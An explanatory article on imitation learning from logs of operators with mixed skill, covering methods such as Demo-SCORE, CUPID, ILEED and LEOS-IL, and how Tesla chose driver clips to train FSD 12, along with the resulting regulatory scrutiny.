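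Keeping only the top tenth of runs was less reliable. With a 5% expert share, it scored 0.04 on the ant task, worse than plain cloning. On 30 ordinary benchmark logs, which contain more good runs, return weighting did about as well as equal weighting overall. All these scores measure reward rather than safety.

Return weights apply to whole runs, so two equally good runs get the same weight even when their actions conflict. The drivers who swerve 30 degrees left or right around an obstacle would still pull the policy towards the middle. *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to recorded actions that are close to what the policy currently does.

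Suppose the policy currently steers 10 degrees left, which is 20 degrees from the left swerve and 40 from the right swerve. Weights are inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so the left swerve gets 80% of the weight. The method then pulls the policy towards the weighted geometric median, the point with the smallest total weighted distance to the recorded actions. In this example the median is the full left swerve, whereas the weighted mean would be only 18 degrees left and might still hit the obstacle.

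This method earned the most reward on five of nine simulated walking and running tasks, including four of the six whose logs mixed programs of different skill. But closeness to the current policy is unrelated to safety. If the policy already favours a reckless operator's action, the constraint makes it favour that action more.

### Why good outcomes can hide recklessness

Correcting for the starting state does not correct for luck during the run. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.6, while the other gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. If a filter keeps only runs with a return above 0.8, every remaining run took the second action and got 1. A policy that copies those runs gets 0.5 on average, less than the safe action gives. The weighting still beat equal weights in three simple control tasks where the simulator replaced 10% of actions with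 random ones, so some randomness is tolerable.

Reckless trips usually end without a crash. Suppose 10% of trips are reckless and 1% of those crash. Deleting every trip that crashed lowers the reckless share only from 10% to about 9.9%, because the other 99% of reckless trips stay in the data.

Return weighting can make matters worse. Suppose a cautious trip has a return of 0.9, a reckless trip has a return of 1 because it is faster, and a crash has a return of 0. At a temperature of 0.1, reckless trips get 23% of the weight. A heavier penalty for crashes would at best bring their share back to about 10%, since it mainly affects the few trips that crashed.

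Grouping the trips by driver is much more informative. Over 200 trips, a reckless driver has an 87% chance of at least one crash. If cautious drivers crash once in 10,000 trips, each has only a 2% chance. Removing all trips by drivers who have crashed would therefore cut the reckless share from 10% to about 1.5%.

This requires knowing who drove each trip, and raw crash counts would be unfair to people who drive more often or on more dangerous roads. Methods that estimate each operator's skill also need to pool many records from the same person.

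### Scoring demonstrations by what the policy learns

Robot demonstration datasets often contain only successes because the people collecting them discard the failures. The demonstrations then can't be ranked by outcome, although some may show techniques that the robot can't reproduce. Several methods from 2025 instead evaluate a demonstration by its effect on the trained policy.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, filter demonstrations by running the policy and looking at where it fails. Their method, Demo-SCORE, trains a policy to imitate all the demonstrations and tests it at several points during training. It uses these test runs to train small classifiers that predict success or failure from the robot's state. It then picks the classifier that works best on runs from the final policy, to avoid relying on the quirks of one stage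 of training. Demo-SCORE applies this classifier to every state in each demonstration, discards demonstrations with a low average predicted chance of success, and trains a new policy on the rest.

The team tried this on a simulated task in which a robot arm places a square nut on a peg. Each of six logs combined a skilled person's demonstrations with those of one or two scripted programs that used other grips. Demo-SCORE discarded between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the log, and raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. The success rate was still 92.0% with only 10 test runs at each earlier stage of training.

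On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, the method raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points. It tended to discard demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap. These techniques had worked for the person steering the robot, so someone reviewing the recordings might not have noticed a problem. But discarding demonstrations narrows the range of states the policy has seen, so the team recommends the method for final training on a task rather than for broad early training.

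A classifier that looks only at states can blame the wrong cause. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimate how the policy's expected return would change if one demonstration had slightly more weight in training. They use influence functions, which approximate the effect of changing a training example without retraining the network. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is proportional to

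$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} R(\tau_k) \sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_k}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big),$$

where $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$ are test runs of the policy and $R$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The influence $I$ estimates how much extra weight on the demonstrated pair $(s,a)$ would raise the log-probability of the action $a'$ that the policy took in state $s'$. The program calculates it from the gradients and curvature of the training loss.

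Suppose half the test runs succeed, and giving a demonstration more weight would raise the total log-probability of the actions by 0.2 in each successful run and by 0.5 in each failed run. The demonstration's score is then 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15, so removing it should help.

In one test, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on the book and vertically if another book did. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background. The policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, even when this made the upper book fall. This confounding limited its success rate to 44%.

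CUPID traced the failures to the horizontal pulls recorded in front of a white background, and filtering these out raised success to 84%. Demo-SCORE seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book instead. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so 84% means 21 successes.

In another test, demonstrations that slid a bin under a shelf outnumbered those that picked it up and placed it there by two to one. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin, so it failed every time. The team could not use Demo-SCORE, which needs some successes to compare with the failures. CUPID needs only the failures, and it raised the success rate to between 84% and 88% by favouring pick-and-place. A measure of demonstration quality did not help because it treated the more varied pick-and-place movements as a sign of poor quality.

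The team also used three simulated tasks, each with 300 demonstrations from people whose skill the benchmark had rated. CUPID selected lower-rated demonstrations than a rival method did, but the policies trained on them succeeded as often or more often. The value of filtering depended on the task. About 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube, while removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse at placing a nut on a peg.

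CUPID and Demo-SCORE both need test runs, which are slow and sometimes dangerous on a real robot. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) avoids test runs by measuring how well a policy predicts the actions in a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. It builds a datamodel, which predicts a policy's performance from the list of records in its training set.

The simplest way to do this is to train many policies on random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression, in which each group of records has a coefficient that estimates its contribution. If the average prediction error is 0.30 with a group and 0.34 without it, including that group lowers the error by about 0.04. For large networks, the team instead differentiates through the training process to find how each record's weight affects the final error. This needs far fewer training runs, but still takes several times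 as much computation as training one policy on all the data.

Across 50 simulated tasks with a mix of expert and clumsy records, policies trained on the tenth of the records that DataMIL ranked highest succeeded about 10% more often than policies trained on the best alternative selection. On one task, they succeeded seven times as often as a policy trained on all the records. DataMIL also chose useful records for a real robot from a large public collection that included no robots of that type. The records it ranked highest and lowest often looked alike, perhaps because they showed different actions in similar scenes.

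All three teams measured task success rather than safety. Demo-SCORE and CUPID could treat a crash as a failure, but only if the policy crashed during testing. If it crashes on 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no crash in 100 test runs and a 78% chance of seeing none in 25. DataMIL could use cautious demonstrations as its target, and so favour records that make the policy more cautious. But its measure averages over every step, so the few steps near danger would have little effect on it.

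### Realistic drivers and useful ones

CUPID's results show that highly rated demonstrations aren't always the most useful. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, found a similar mismatch when simulated drivers share the road with the learner rather than demonstrating what to do. They trained each driving policy by trial and error in motorway traffic with one of eight kinds of simulated driver.

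Three of the eight kinds of driver followed standard traffic models and almost never crashed. Another three had learned from recordings of German motorways, but crashed 45% to 63% of the time. The other two acted at random and crashed more than 90% of the time. The team then tested every policy among all eight kinds of driver.

Policies trained among the crash-prone learned drivers generally coped well with the orderly ones, while policies trained among orderly drivers did worse among the crash-prone ones. The policies trained in difficult traffic may have learned to handle more situations. But training among random drivers worked badly, so frequent crashes alone don't make traffic useful for training.

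Training with the partner used in the test also didn't always produce the best policy. When tested among drivers following one of the standard models, a policy trained with that model earned an average reward of 26.9, less than policies trained with five of the other kinds of partner. None of the usual measures of realism reliably identified the best training partner in both this task and a second one, in which a person hands an object to a robot.

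The reward combined speed with safe driving, so a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. The overall ranking also weighted tests among very unrealistic drivers the same as tests among orderly ones. Still, the results fit those from *FOSP*, where unsafe runs helped a learner that used them to learn about danger instead of copying them.

### States where a small error matters

Some steps in a run need more accurate copying than others. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, look for states in which a slightly wrong action can make the task fail. Their method, SCRIM, clones the demonstrations and then trains an adversary, a second network that adds small disturbances to the clone's actions in order to make it fail. Another network learns $\bar Q(s,a)$, a number that rises as failure becomes more likely. The criticality of a state with demonstrated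 action $a$ is

$$C(s) = \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} \bar Q(s, a+\delta) - \bar Q(s,a),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest disturbance allowed. When a robot picks up a hammer, for example, criticality peaks just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle. An error while the arm is still far away matters less because the robot can correct it.

SCRIM gives critical states more weight in cloning. The team set the strength of the weights by keeping the effective sample size between 41% and 70% of the data, depending on the task. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, although success at inserting a peg did not improve. On a real robot arm, success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging up a roll of tape, with 25 trials per policy.

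Much stronger weighting did little harm on the simulated cube-stacking task. With an effective sample size of 9%, the success rate was 87%, compared with 91% at the best setting and 68% for plain cloning. These demonstrations came from experts, so concentrating the weight on a few states did not mean relying on an unusually lucky or reckless operator.

Averaging criticality over a run can also help identify a fragile success. In one cube-stacking demonstration with a high average, the upper cube ended barely balanced on the edge of the lower one, while in another with a low average, it sat safely in the middle. Filtering by outcome would keep both demonstrations. A similar score might identify a reckless trip that ended well, but the team measured task failure, not safety violations. Training the adversary also took 50 to 150 disturbed runs on the real robot, which would be unacceptable with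 cars on public roads. Simulation could avoid this, and a test in a simulated copy of the cube-stacking task gave similar scores.

In a mixed log, giving critical states more weight could also reinforce the wrong behaviour. If every near-collision record had ten times the weight, for example, most of those records would still come from reckless drivers, and the clone would only learn to copy the same mix more accurately.

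## Chess players and robot operators of unknown skill

Many logs record who acted, even when nobody has rated their skill. A chess site stores the players' names with every game, and a robotics lab usually knows who was holding the controller. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) uses these identities to estimate each operator's skill while learning a policy. Its method, ILEED, needs no rewards, unlike methods that weight runs by their return.

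### Skill as the chance of acting well

ILEED assumes that there is one good policy, $\pi^*$, and that an operator in any state either follows it or picks an action at random. If operator $i$ has skill $\rho_i(s)$ in state $s$, and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

Suppose there are four possible actions and the good policy always turns left. An operator with a skill of 0.6 turns left 70% of the time and takes each of the other actions 10% of the time. A robot arm's movements are continuous, so for robot operators a lower skill means that their actions spread more widely around the good ones.

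An operator's skill can vary from state to state. A network gives each state a short list of numbers that represent how much each hidden ability matters there, and each operator has a matching list of strengths. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the results and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

Nobody supplies the good policy or the skills, so the program looks for the combination that makes the log most probable. It maximises the log-likelihood

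$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log\!\left[\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}\right],$$

where $D_i$ is operator $i$'s part of the log and $\pi$ is the current estimate of the good policy. If an operator often disagrees with that estimate, lowering the operator's skill raises the likelihood. The operator's records then have less effect on the policy, because the random term already explains them.

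For example, suppose the policy gives a recorded action a probability of 0.5, and there are four possible actions. If the operator's skill is 0.9, there is a 95% chance that the action came from the good policy rather than from a random choice. If the skill is 0.1, the chance is 18%. The next training step weights each record by this chance, so the more skilled operator's record counts about five times as much. If every skill is fixed at 1, all records count equally and the method becomes ordinary cloning.

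However, the log may not be enough to determine the operators' skills. Suppose drivers can only roll through a stop sign or stop, and one driver rolls through 5% of signs and another through 20%. These rates would be exactly the same whether the good policy never rolls through and the drivers' skills are 0.9 and 0.6, or it rolls through 5% of signs and their skills are 1 and 0.67.

Beliaev and colleagues proved that this ambiguity can be resolved using other states that require overlapping abilities, because changing an operator's skill at one kind of junction also changes it elsewhere. The proof assumes that the abilities each state requires are known, but in practice the program has to learn them from the same log.

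### Six people steering a robot arm

The main test of ILEED on human data uses Robomimic, a benchmark introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). People steered simulated robot arms by remote control to lift a cube, move a can, place a square nut on a rod, and do harder tasks. For each task in the proficient set, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. In the mixed set, six operators recorded 50 each. Two were experienced (labelled "better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse").

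The mixed set has 100 more demonstrations per task, yet policies trained on it usually did worse. On the nut task, plain cloning succeeded in 78.7% of trials with the proficient set and 52.7% with the mixed one. When the cloned policy had a memory of recent steps, its success rate fell only from 84.0% to 78.0%. Memory may help a policy keep to one operator's style during a run, although the team did not test this explanation.

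On this task, two standard offline reinforcement learning methods trained on the mixed set succeeded in 14.0% and 0.7% of trials. The first had worked well on program-generated logs, so results from simulated operators may not carry over to people.

Beliaev and colleagues added one skill number per operator to the clone with memory. The table gives success rates on the nut task, averaged over three training runs.

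| Operators in the log | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 22.0% | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay | 27.3% | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better | 58.7% | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and okay | 28.7% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 46.7% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 56.7% | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 52.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Adding the inexperienced pair's records to those of the experienced pair worsened plain cloning but improved cloning with memory. Whether a weak operator's data are worth keeping therefore depends partly on the learning method.

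ILEED's average gain over cloning with memory was 4.8 percentage points. It gained about 7 points when the log came from a single pair of similarly rated people, but only about 3 when the log mixed pairs. If the benefit came mainly from separating strong operators from weak ones, the gain should be larger on the mixed logs. Some of it may therefore have another cause, although two people in the same pair may still differ in skill, and with only three training runs the difference could be due to chance.

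### Grid worlds and chess endgames

The team also tested ILEED in four small grid worlds, where a program has to reach a square, cross a strip of lava, avoid obstacles or unlock a door. They made ten operators for each world by replacing some of a trained program's actions with random ones, which is exactly how ILEED assumes operators behave. In the obstacle world, with one operator at a skill of 0.99 and nine at 0.01, plain cloning scored 0.18, ILEED scored 0.91 and the trained program scored 0.95.

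Cloning scored only 0.63 even when all ten operators had a skill of 0.99, while ILEED scored 0.94. Random errors can't explain cloning's low score, because the trained program still scored 0.94 when a tenth of its actions were random. So ILEED's advantage in this world does not come only from ignoring bad operators.

Another test put three of the worlds in a row and used three operators, each expert in one world and almost random in the other two. The best operator averaged 0.44 and plain cloning 0.10, while ILEED reached 0.70 by combining the operators' strengths. With a single skill number per operator, ILEED reached only 0.19. This was the only experiment where letting skill vary by state helped.

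Beliaev and colleagues took chess endgames with only kings and pawns from about 10 million online games. They sorted the players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one operator. The program had neither the rules nor the ratings, but its skill estimates ranked the groups correctly, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

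The resulting chess policy was still poor. It lost an average of 3.27 pawns' worth of advantage per move, as measured by the chess program Stockfish, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random play.

The paper reports that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. These appear to be 16 grid-world comparisons and the seven in the table above, with chess left out. ILEED came first outright in 13, tied for first in eight and lost in two, both in the door-unlocking world.

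### Guessing who acted

People's mistakes are rarely random in ILEED's sense. Someone may grip a cup too low every time, for example. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the random part with an unknown bad policy. In its method, LEOS-IL, an operator's skill $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of their records that come from the good policy. The rest come from the bad policy, which all operators share.

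The method first trains a classifier to guess which operator produced each state-action pair. Training requires only the operators' names, not quality labels. If the operators differ in skill, the guess also carries information about quality, because skilled operators take good actions more often.

If two operators with skills of 0.8 and 0.3 produce logs of equal size, an action that only the good policy takes appears in the two logs in a ratio of 0.8 to 0.3. The probability that the first operator took it is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. For an action that only the bad policy takes, the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or 0.22. For actions that both policies take, it lies between these two values.

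To convert guesses into scores, let $x$ be the probability that an action is good if good and bad behaviour are equally common overall. For operator $i$, who supplies a share $\mu_i$ of the records, the ideal guess is

$$T_i(x) = \frac{\mu_i\,[\alpha_i x + (1-\alpha_i)(1-x)]}{\sum_j \mu_j\,[\alpha_j x + (1-\alpha_j)(1-x)]}.$$

In the example, a guess of 0.5 for the first operator corresponds to a score of 0.5, and a guess of 0.6 to a score of about 0.71.

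If both operators had the same skill, the guess would be 0.5 for every action, regardless of its quality. When their skills differ only slightly, the guess varies little. For skills of 0.15 and 0.13, it ranges only from 0.49 to 0.54, so a small classifier error can make a bad action look good.

Even with a perfect classifier, we can't tell which of the two classes is good. Swapping good and bad changes skills of 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.7, and every score $x$ to $1-x$, but leaves all the guesses unchanged. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to check a few records. If most of the labels on those records are wrong, the program reverses every label. They used five checks, though one worked about as well in a test on a simulated four-legged robot.

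The skills are also unknown at first, so the program starts with random values and alternates between two steps. It trains the scoring network using the current skills, then sets each operator's skill to the fraction of their records that score above 0.5. If the estimated skills end up almost identical, it starts again.

The learner then practises in a simulator, using the scores as a reward, and the program keeps refining the scores as the learner reaches new states. LEOS-IL therefore needs trial and error, whereas ILEED learns from the log alone.

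The team tested it on simulated walking, running and swimming robots. Each of six operators supplied 5,000 records, mixing the actions of a fully trained program with those of an early version of it. In one test the operators' skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the other from 0.05 to 0.15.

| | Skills 0.1 to 0.9 | Skills 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated skill, by task | below 0.004 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
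| Records labelled good that were good, before practice | at least 99.9% | 43% to 79% |
| The same, after practice | at least 99.9% | 88% to 99.9% |

In the narrow range, the program ranked the operators correctly but overestimated all of them. On the four-legged robot, for example, it put the weakest at 0.15 instead of 0.05. The team also varied the number of operators on that robot:

| Operators | Error, skills 0.1 to 0.9 | Error, skills 0.05 to 0.15 |
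|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00096 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.00045 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.00027 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 0.00025 | 0.023 |

Having few operators made little difference when their skills were far apart. When their skills were close, the error was largest with two operators, though it was also larger with six than with four. The final policy earned similar rewards in every case because practice corrected many of the wrong labels.

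With six operators, the learned policy scored about 6,100 on this robot in the wide range and 5,900 in the narrow one. The fully trained program scored about 6,800 and its early version 1,300. ILEED scored about 1,400 in both tests, but it was trained without any practice.

The tests of LEOS-IL also used information that a real user would not have. During practice, LEOS-IL keeps a set of the highest-scoring records, and the team matched the size of this set to the true fraction of good records. In the narrow test that fraction was 10%. Keeping 20% instead cut the reward from about 5,900 to 1,800, while keeping 5% did almost no harm, so guessing too low seems safer than guessing too high.

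### Outvoting weaker chess players

A learner can sometimes overcome operators' mistakes without knowing who made them. Zhang and colleagues used chess to test their result that choosing the most probable action can beat every expert in the log. They trained three language-model-style networks to predict the next character in written records of online games, without giving them the board or the rules. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and the third from those rated up to 1500.

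The team then had each model play 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. This was higher than the ratings of the best players in their training data, a result the team calls transcendence. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared.

Suppose players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and spread their errors evenly over four other moves, at 15% each. A model that samples moves at these rates errs 60% of the time, while one that always takes the most probable move never errs. But if 45% of players fall for the same trap and 40% still find the best move, the trap is the most probable move, and lowering the temperature to zero raises the error rate from 60% to 100%.

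Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

The third model did not beat its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because its data were less diverse, and found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. But their measure of variety doesn't separate good moves from bad, so it would also fall if stronger players agreed on the best move more often.

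*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, controlled the errors directly. The team invented about 54,500 facts about fictional people and places, then trained a small language model on paragraphs by simulated authors who each got some facts wrong, independently of the others. With 100 authors who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

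Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions, so a vote may give the wrong answer. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, as when lawyers supply most of the text about law. In their second experiment, authors had different specialities and wrote less about subjects they knew poorly. With enough authors, the model's accuracy was almost perfect, even when each author knew only 1% of the facts. But the program still appears to have drawn each author's errors separately, so the experiment did not include widely shared misconceptions.

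### Skilled operators with the same bad habit

All three approaches handle novices' scattered errors better than habits that reckless operators repeat and may share. None of these studies tested a log in which several skilled operators had the same unsafe habit, so most of what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

In the earlier near-collision example, cautious drivers supply 900 records and brake 95% of the time, while reckless drivers supply 5,000 and brake 20% of the time. If skill can vary by state, ILEED can treat braking as the good action and the reckless drivers as acting at random, which gives a log-likelihood of about −3,640, or it can treat pressing on as good and the cautious drivers as acting at random, which gives about −3,130. The second explanation fits better, so ILEED would rate the reckless drivers as the experts.

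A single skill number per driver wouldn't reliably separate cautious drivers from reckless ones. Both groups drive competently in ordinary traffic, which makes up most of the log, so both would get high ratings. ILEED would then treat near-collisions much as ordinary cloning does.

One study partly tested this weakness. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended ILEED to separate two faults. Their method, IRLEED, infers the reward that operators seem to pursue, and assumes that operator $i$ acts with probability

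$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta_i\, Q_i(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q_i$ is the total reward that follows an action, as operator $i$ values it. The operator's valuation is the true reward plus a personal bias. The precision $\beta_i$ is low for an operator who acts erratically and high for one who acts consistently. A novice would have low precision, while a reckless expert would have high precision and a bias towards speed.

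The two researchers simulated three pilots landing a spacecraft and trained the policies from the logs alone. When the pilots were erratic but unbiased, ILEED earned 1.06 times the best pilot's return. When the pilots were consistent but biased, ILEED earned 0.85 times the best pilot's return, and IRLEED earned 1.14 times. In the simpler task of balancing a pole, also with consistent but biased operators, both methods earned 1.05 times the best operator's return.

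These results support the concern about consistent habits, but the program drew each pilot's bias independently, so the biases could partly cancel out. A shared bias would be harder to detect. IRLEED's training penalises large personal biases, so if every driver undervalued safety by the same amount, the explanation with the smallest penalty would be that safety really is worth less.

LEOS-IL allows for consistent mistakes, but it assumes there is only one good policy and one bad one. Suppose it rates a cautious expert and a reckless expert at a skill of 0.9 and a novice at 0.3, and their logs are equally large. If only the reckless expert rolls through stop signs, an ideal classifier would attribute every rolled stop to that person. But under the formula, the probability assigned to the reckless expert can only range from 0.11 for a bad action to 0.43 for a good one. Training would push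 it towards 0.43, so rolling through a stop sign would get the highest possible score.

The expert's check might not catch this. It only determines whether the program reverses all its labels, and a few randomly chosen records would probably show ordinary driving, which the program had labelled correctly. The check could be more useful if the log contained only skilled operators, some cautious and some reckless. They would then differ mainly in their attitude to risk, and the expert could say which group was safe.

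Relying on people to supply data mainly where they are competent may also work badly for safety. For two sources $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that a model that samples from the blend can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(p(a\mid x)-p(b\mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is a source's average reward in situation $x$ and $p$ is the probability that a record of that situation came from that source. In other words, the better source must tend to supply more of the data. In the near-collision example, if braking earns a reward of 1 and pressing on earns 0, the product is 0.75 × (−0.69), or about −0.52. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, but careful drivers have fewer near-collisions.

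## Tesla's choice of which drivers to copy

Tesla had people judge its customers' driving clip by clip, instead of estimating each driver's skill from the log. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to pay attention throughout. Engineers used to write rules for its planner, the software that decides where the car goes next, but in FSD 12 they replaced those rules with a neural network. Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023) quotes Shroff, a Tesla engineer, describing a network that "learns from millions of examples of what humans have done".

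The examples came from video clips recorded by customers' cars. The planner project had analysed 10 million of them by early 2023, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. If each clip lasted 10 seconds, that would be about 27,800 hours of driving.

Labellers graded the clips, and according to Tesla North, Tesla trained only on those that resembled the work of a "five-star Uber driver". Because labellers graded individual clips rather than drivers, a customer who merged well but rolled through stop signs could still provide good examples of merging.

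But a passenger's rating is an odd test of safety. Passengers notice jerky braking and missed turns, so the standard should filter out many of a novice's mistakes. However, a reckless driver who rolls smoothly through an empty junction at 10 km/h without stopping may well get five stars. Unless the labellers also checked each clip against traffic law, they could have kept illegal driving that felt smooth and discarded legal driving that was clumsy.

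### How much grading can change at a stop sign

As an illustration, suppose customers' cars record 100,000 trips past stop signs, and the drivers stop fully on only 2%. A model trained to imitate these drivers would roll through nearly every sign, and one that always took the most common action would roll through them all. To get a car that stops, Tesla would have to discard most of the rolled stops or give the full stops much more weight in training.

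| Rolled stops discarded | Full stops left | Rolled stops left | Share of full stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 9,800 | 17% |
| 99% | 2,000 | 980 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 2,000 | 98 | 95% |

If labellers remove 90% of the rolled stops, rolling is still almost five times as common as stopping in the remaining log. If they remove 99%, a car that always takes the most common action will stop every time, but a car that samples actions in proportion to how often they appear in the log will still roll through a third of the signs.

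The alternative is to oversample, which means showing the network the same full stops many times. If full stops make up a fraction $p$ of the log and Tesla wants them to make up a fraction $q$ of the training data, each one needs a weight of

$$k = \frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}$$

relative to a rolled stop. With $p$ at 2%, the weight is 49 for an even split and 441 for a 90% share.

Even when full stops make up half the training data overall, their share can vary widely between busy and empty junctions. Drivers probably stop fully most often when other traffic forces them to. Suppose 20,000 of the recorded trips met cross traffic, and 1,900 of the 2,000 full stops happened on those trips. Weighting every full stop by 49 would then make full stops 84% of the training data at busy junctions but only 6% at empty ones, so the car would learn to stop for traffic rather than for the sign.

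Fixing this requires a separate weight for each kind of situation. Each of the 100 full stops at empty junctions would need a weight of 799 to balance the rolled stops there. Those 100 clips would then have a large influence on the car's behaviour, and if many of them came from learner drivers, the car might pick up learners' other habits too.

### Rolling stops that engineers had programmed

Tesla's cars already rolled through stop signs before FSD 12, because engineers had programmed them to. An earlier version, FSD Beta, had a function that let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The function worked only where the speed limits were 30 mph or lower and the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled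 nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the function with a software update.

That behaviour came from a written rule with written conditions, so engineers could switch it off without having to work out its cause. If a learned planner rolls through stop signs, there is no such rule to delete, and Tesla would have to change the training data and retrain the network, or add a separate check that overrides the network's output.

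### What labellers say Tesla told them

In 2024 Business Insider reported that Tesla had told some labellers to ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red. It had interviewed 17 current and former workers, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*, which includes no response from Tesla. One former worker thought the aim was to make the system "drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules".

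The report concerned Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, and it is unclear how the instruction affected the planner. If labellers approved clips in which drivers ignored a no-turn sign, a network trained on those clips would copy the illegal turn. If they only left the sign unmarked, the car might never learn to recognise such signs, and could turn illegally without copying anyone.

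In May 2026 Reuters published interviews with nine former labellers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. The labellers had annotated examples of good and bad driving, including clips of FSD in control. Five former employees said these clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One said cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Another described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

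The reporters did not see the videos. Labellers also saw only the clips Tesla assigned them, and some teams worked specifically on failures, so their accounts are weak evidence of how often FSD speeds. The accounts are better evidence of what Tesla asked its staff to work on, since several people described the same priorities.

Some of those priorities came from outside the company. Four former employees told Reuters that Tesla often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. For example, Tesla worked on railway crossings after reports of cars failing to stop at them. Mistakes that got no publicity presumably took longer to address.

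Tesla also focused its training on particular places. In the six months before it launched driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, its labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 and worked mainly on that launch. One former employee said the small service area let Tesla train the software extensively on specific manoeuvres on specific streets. This focus raises the share of training data from Austin, regardless of who was driving.

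Former labellers recalled that each update improved some of FSD's behaviour and made other behaviour worse. One reason may be that giving some situations extra weight leaves less for the rest.

### The federal investigations

NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations in October 2025, covering about 2.88 million cars. The document that opened it, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports involved cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes.

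These violations don't look much like ordinary human habits. In some of the red-light crashes, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive into the junction while the light was still red. Few drivers do that, and a labeller would be unlikely to rate it five stars. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This repetition suggests that the software misread something about the junction, such as which light applied to which lane.

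Copying could still have played a part, though the public documents don't show whether it did. Drivers in most of the United States may turn right at a red light after stopping, and a network that copies them might wrongly stop and then drive through a red light when going straight ahead.

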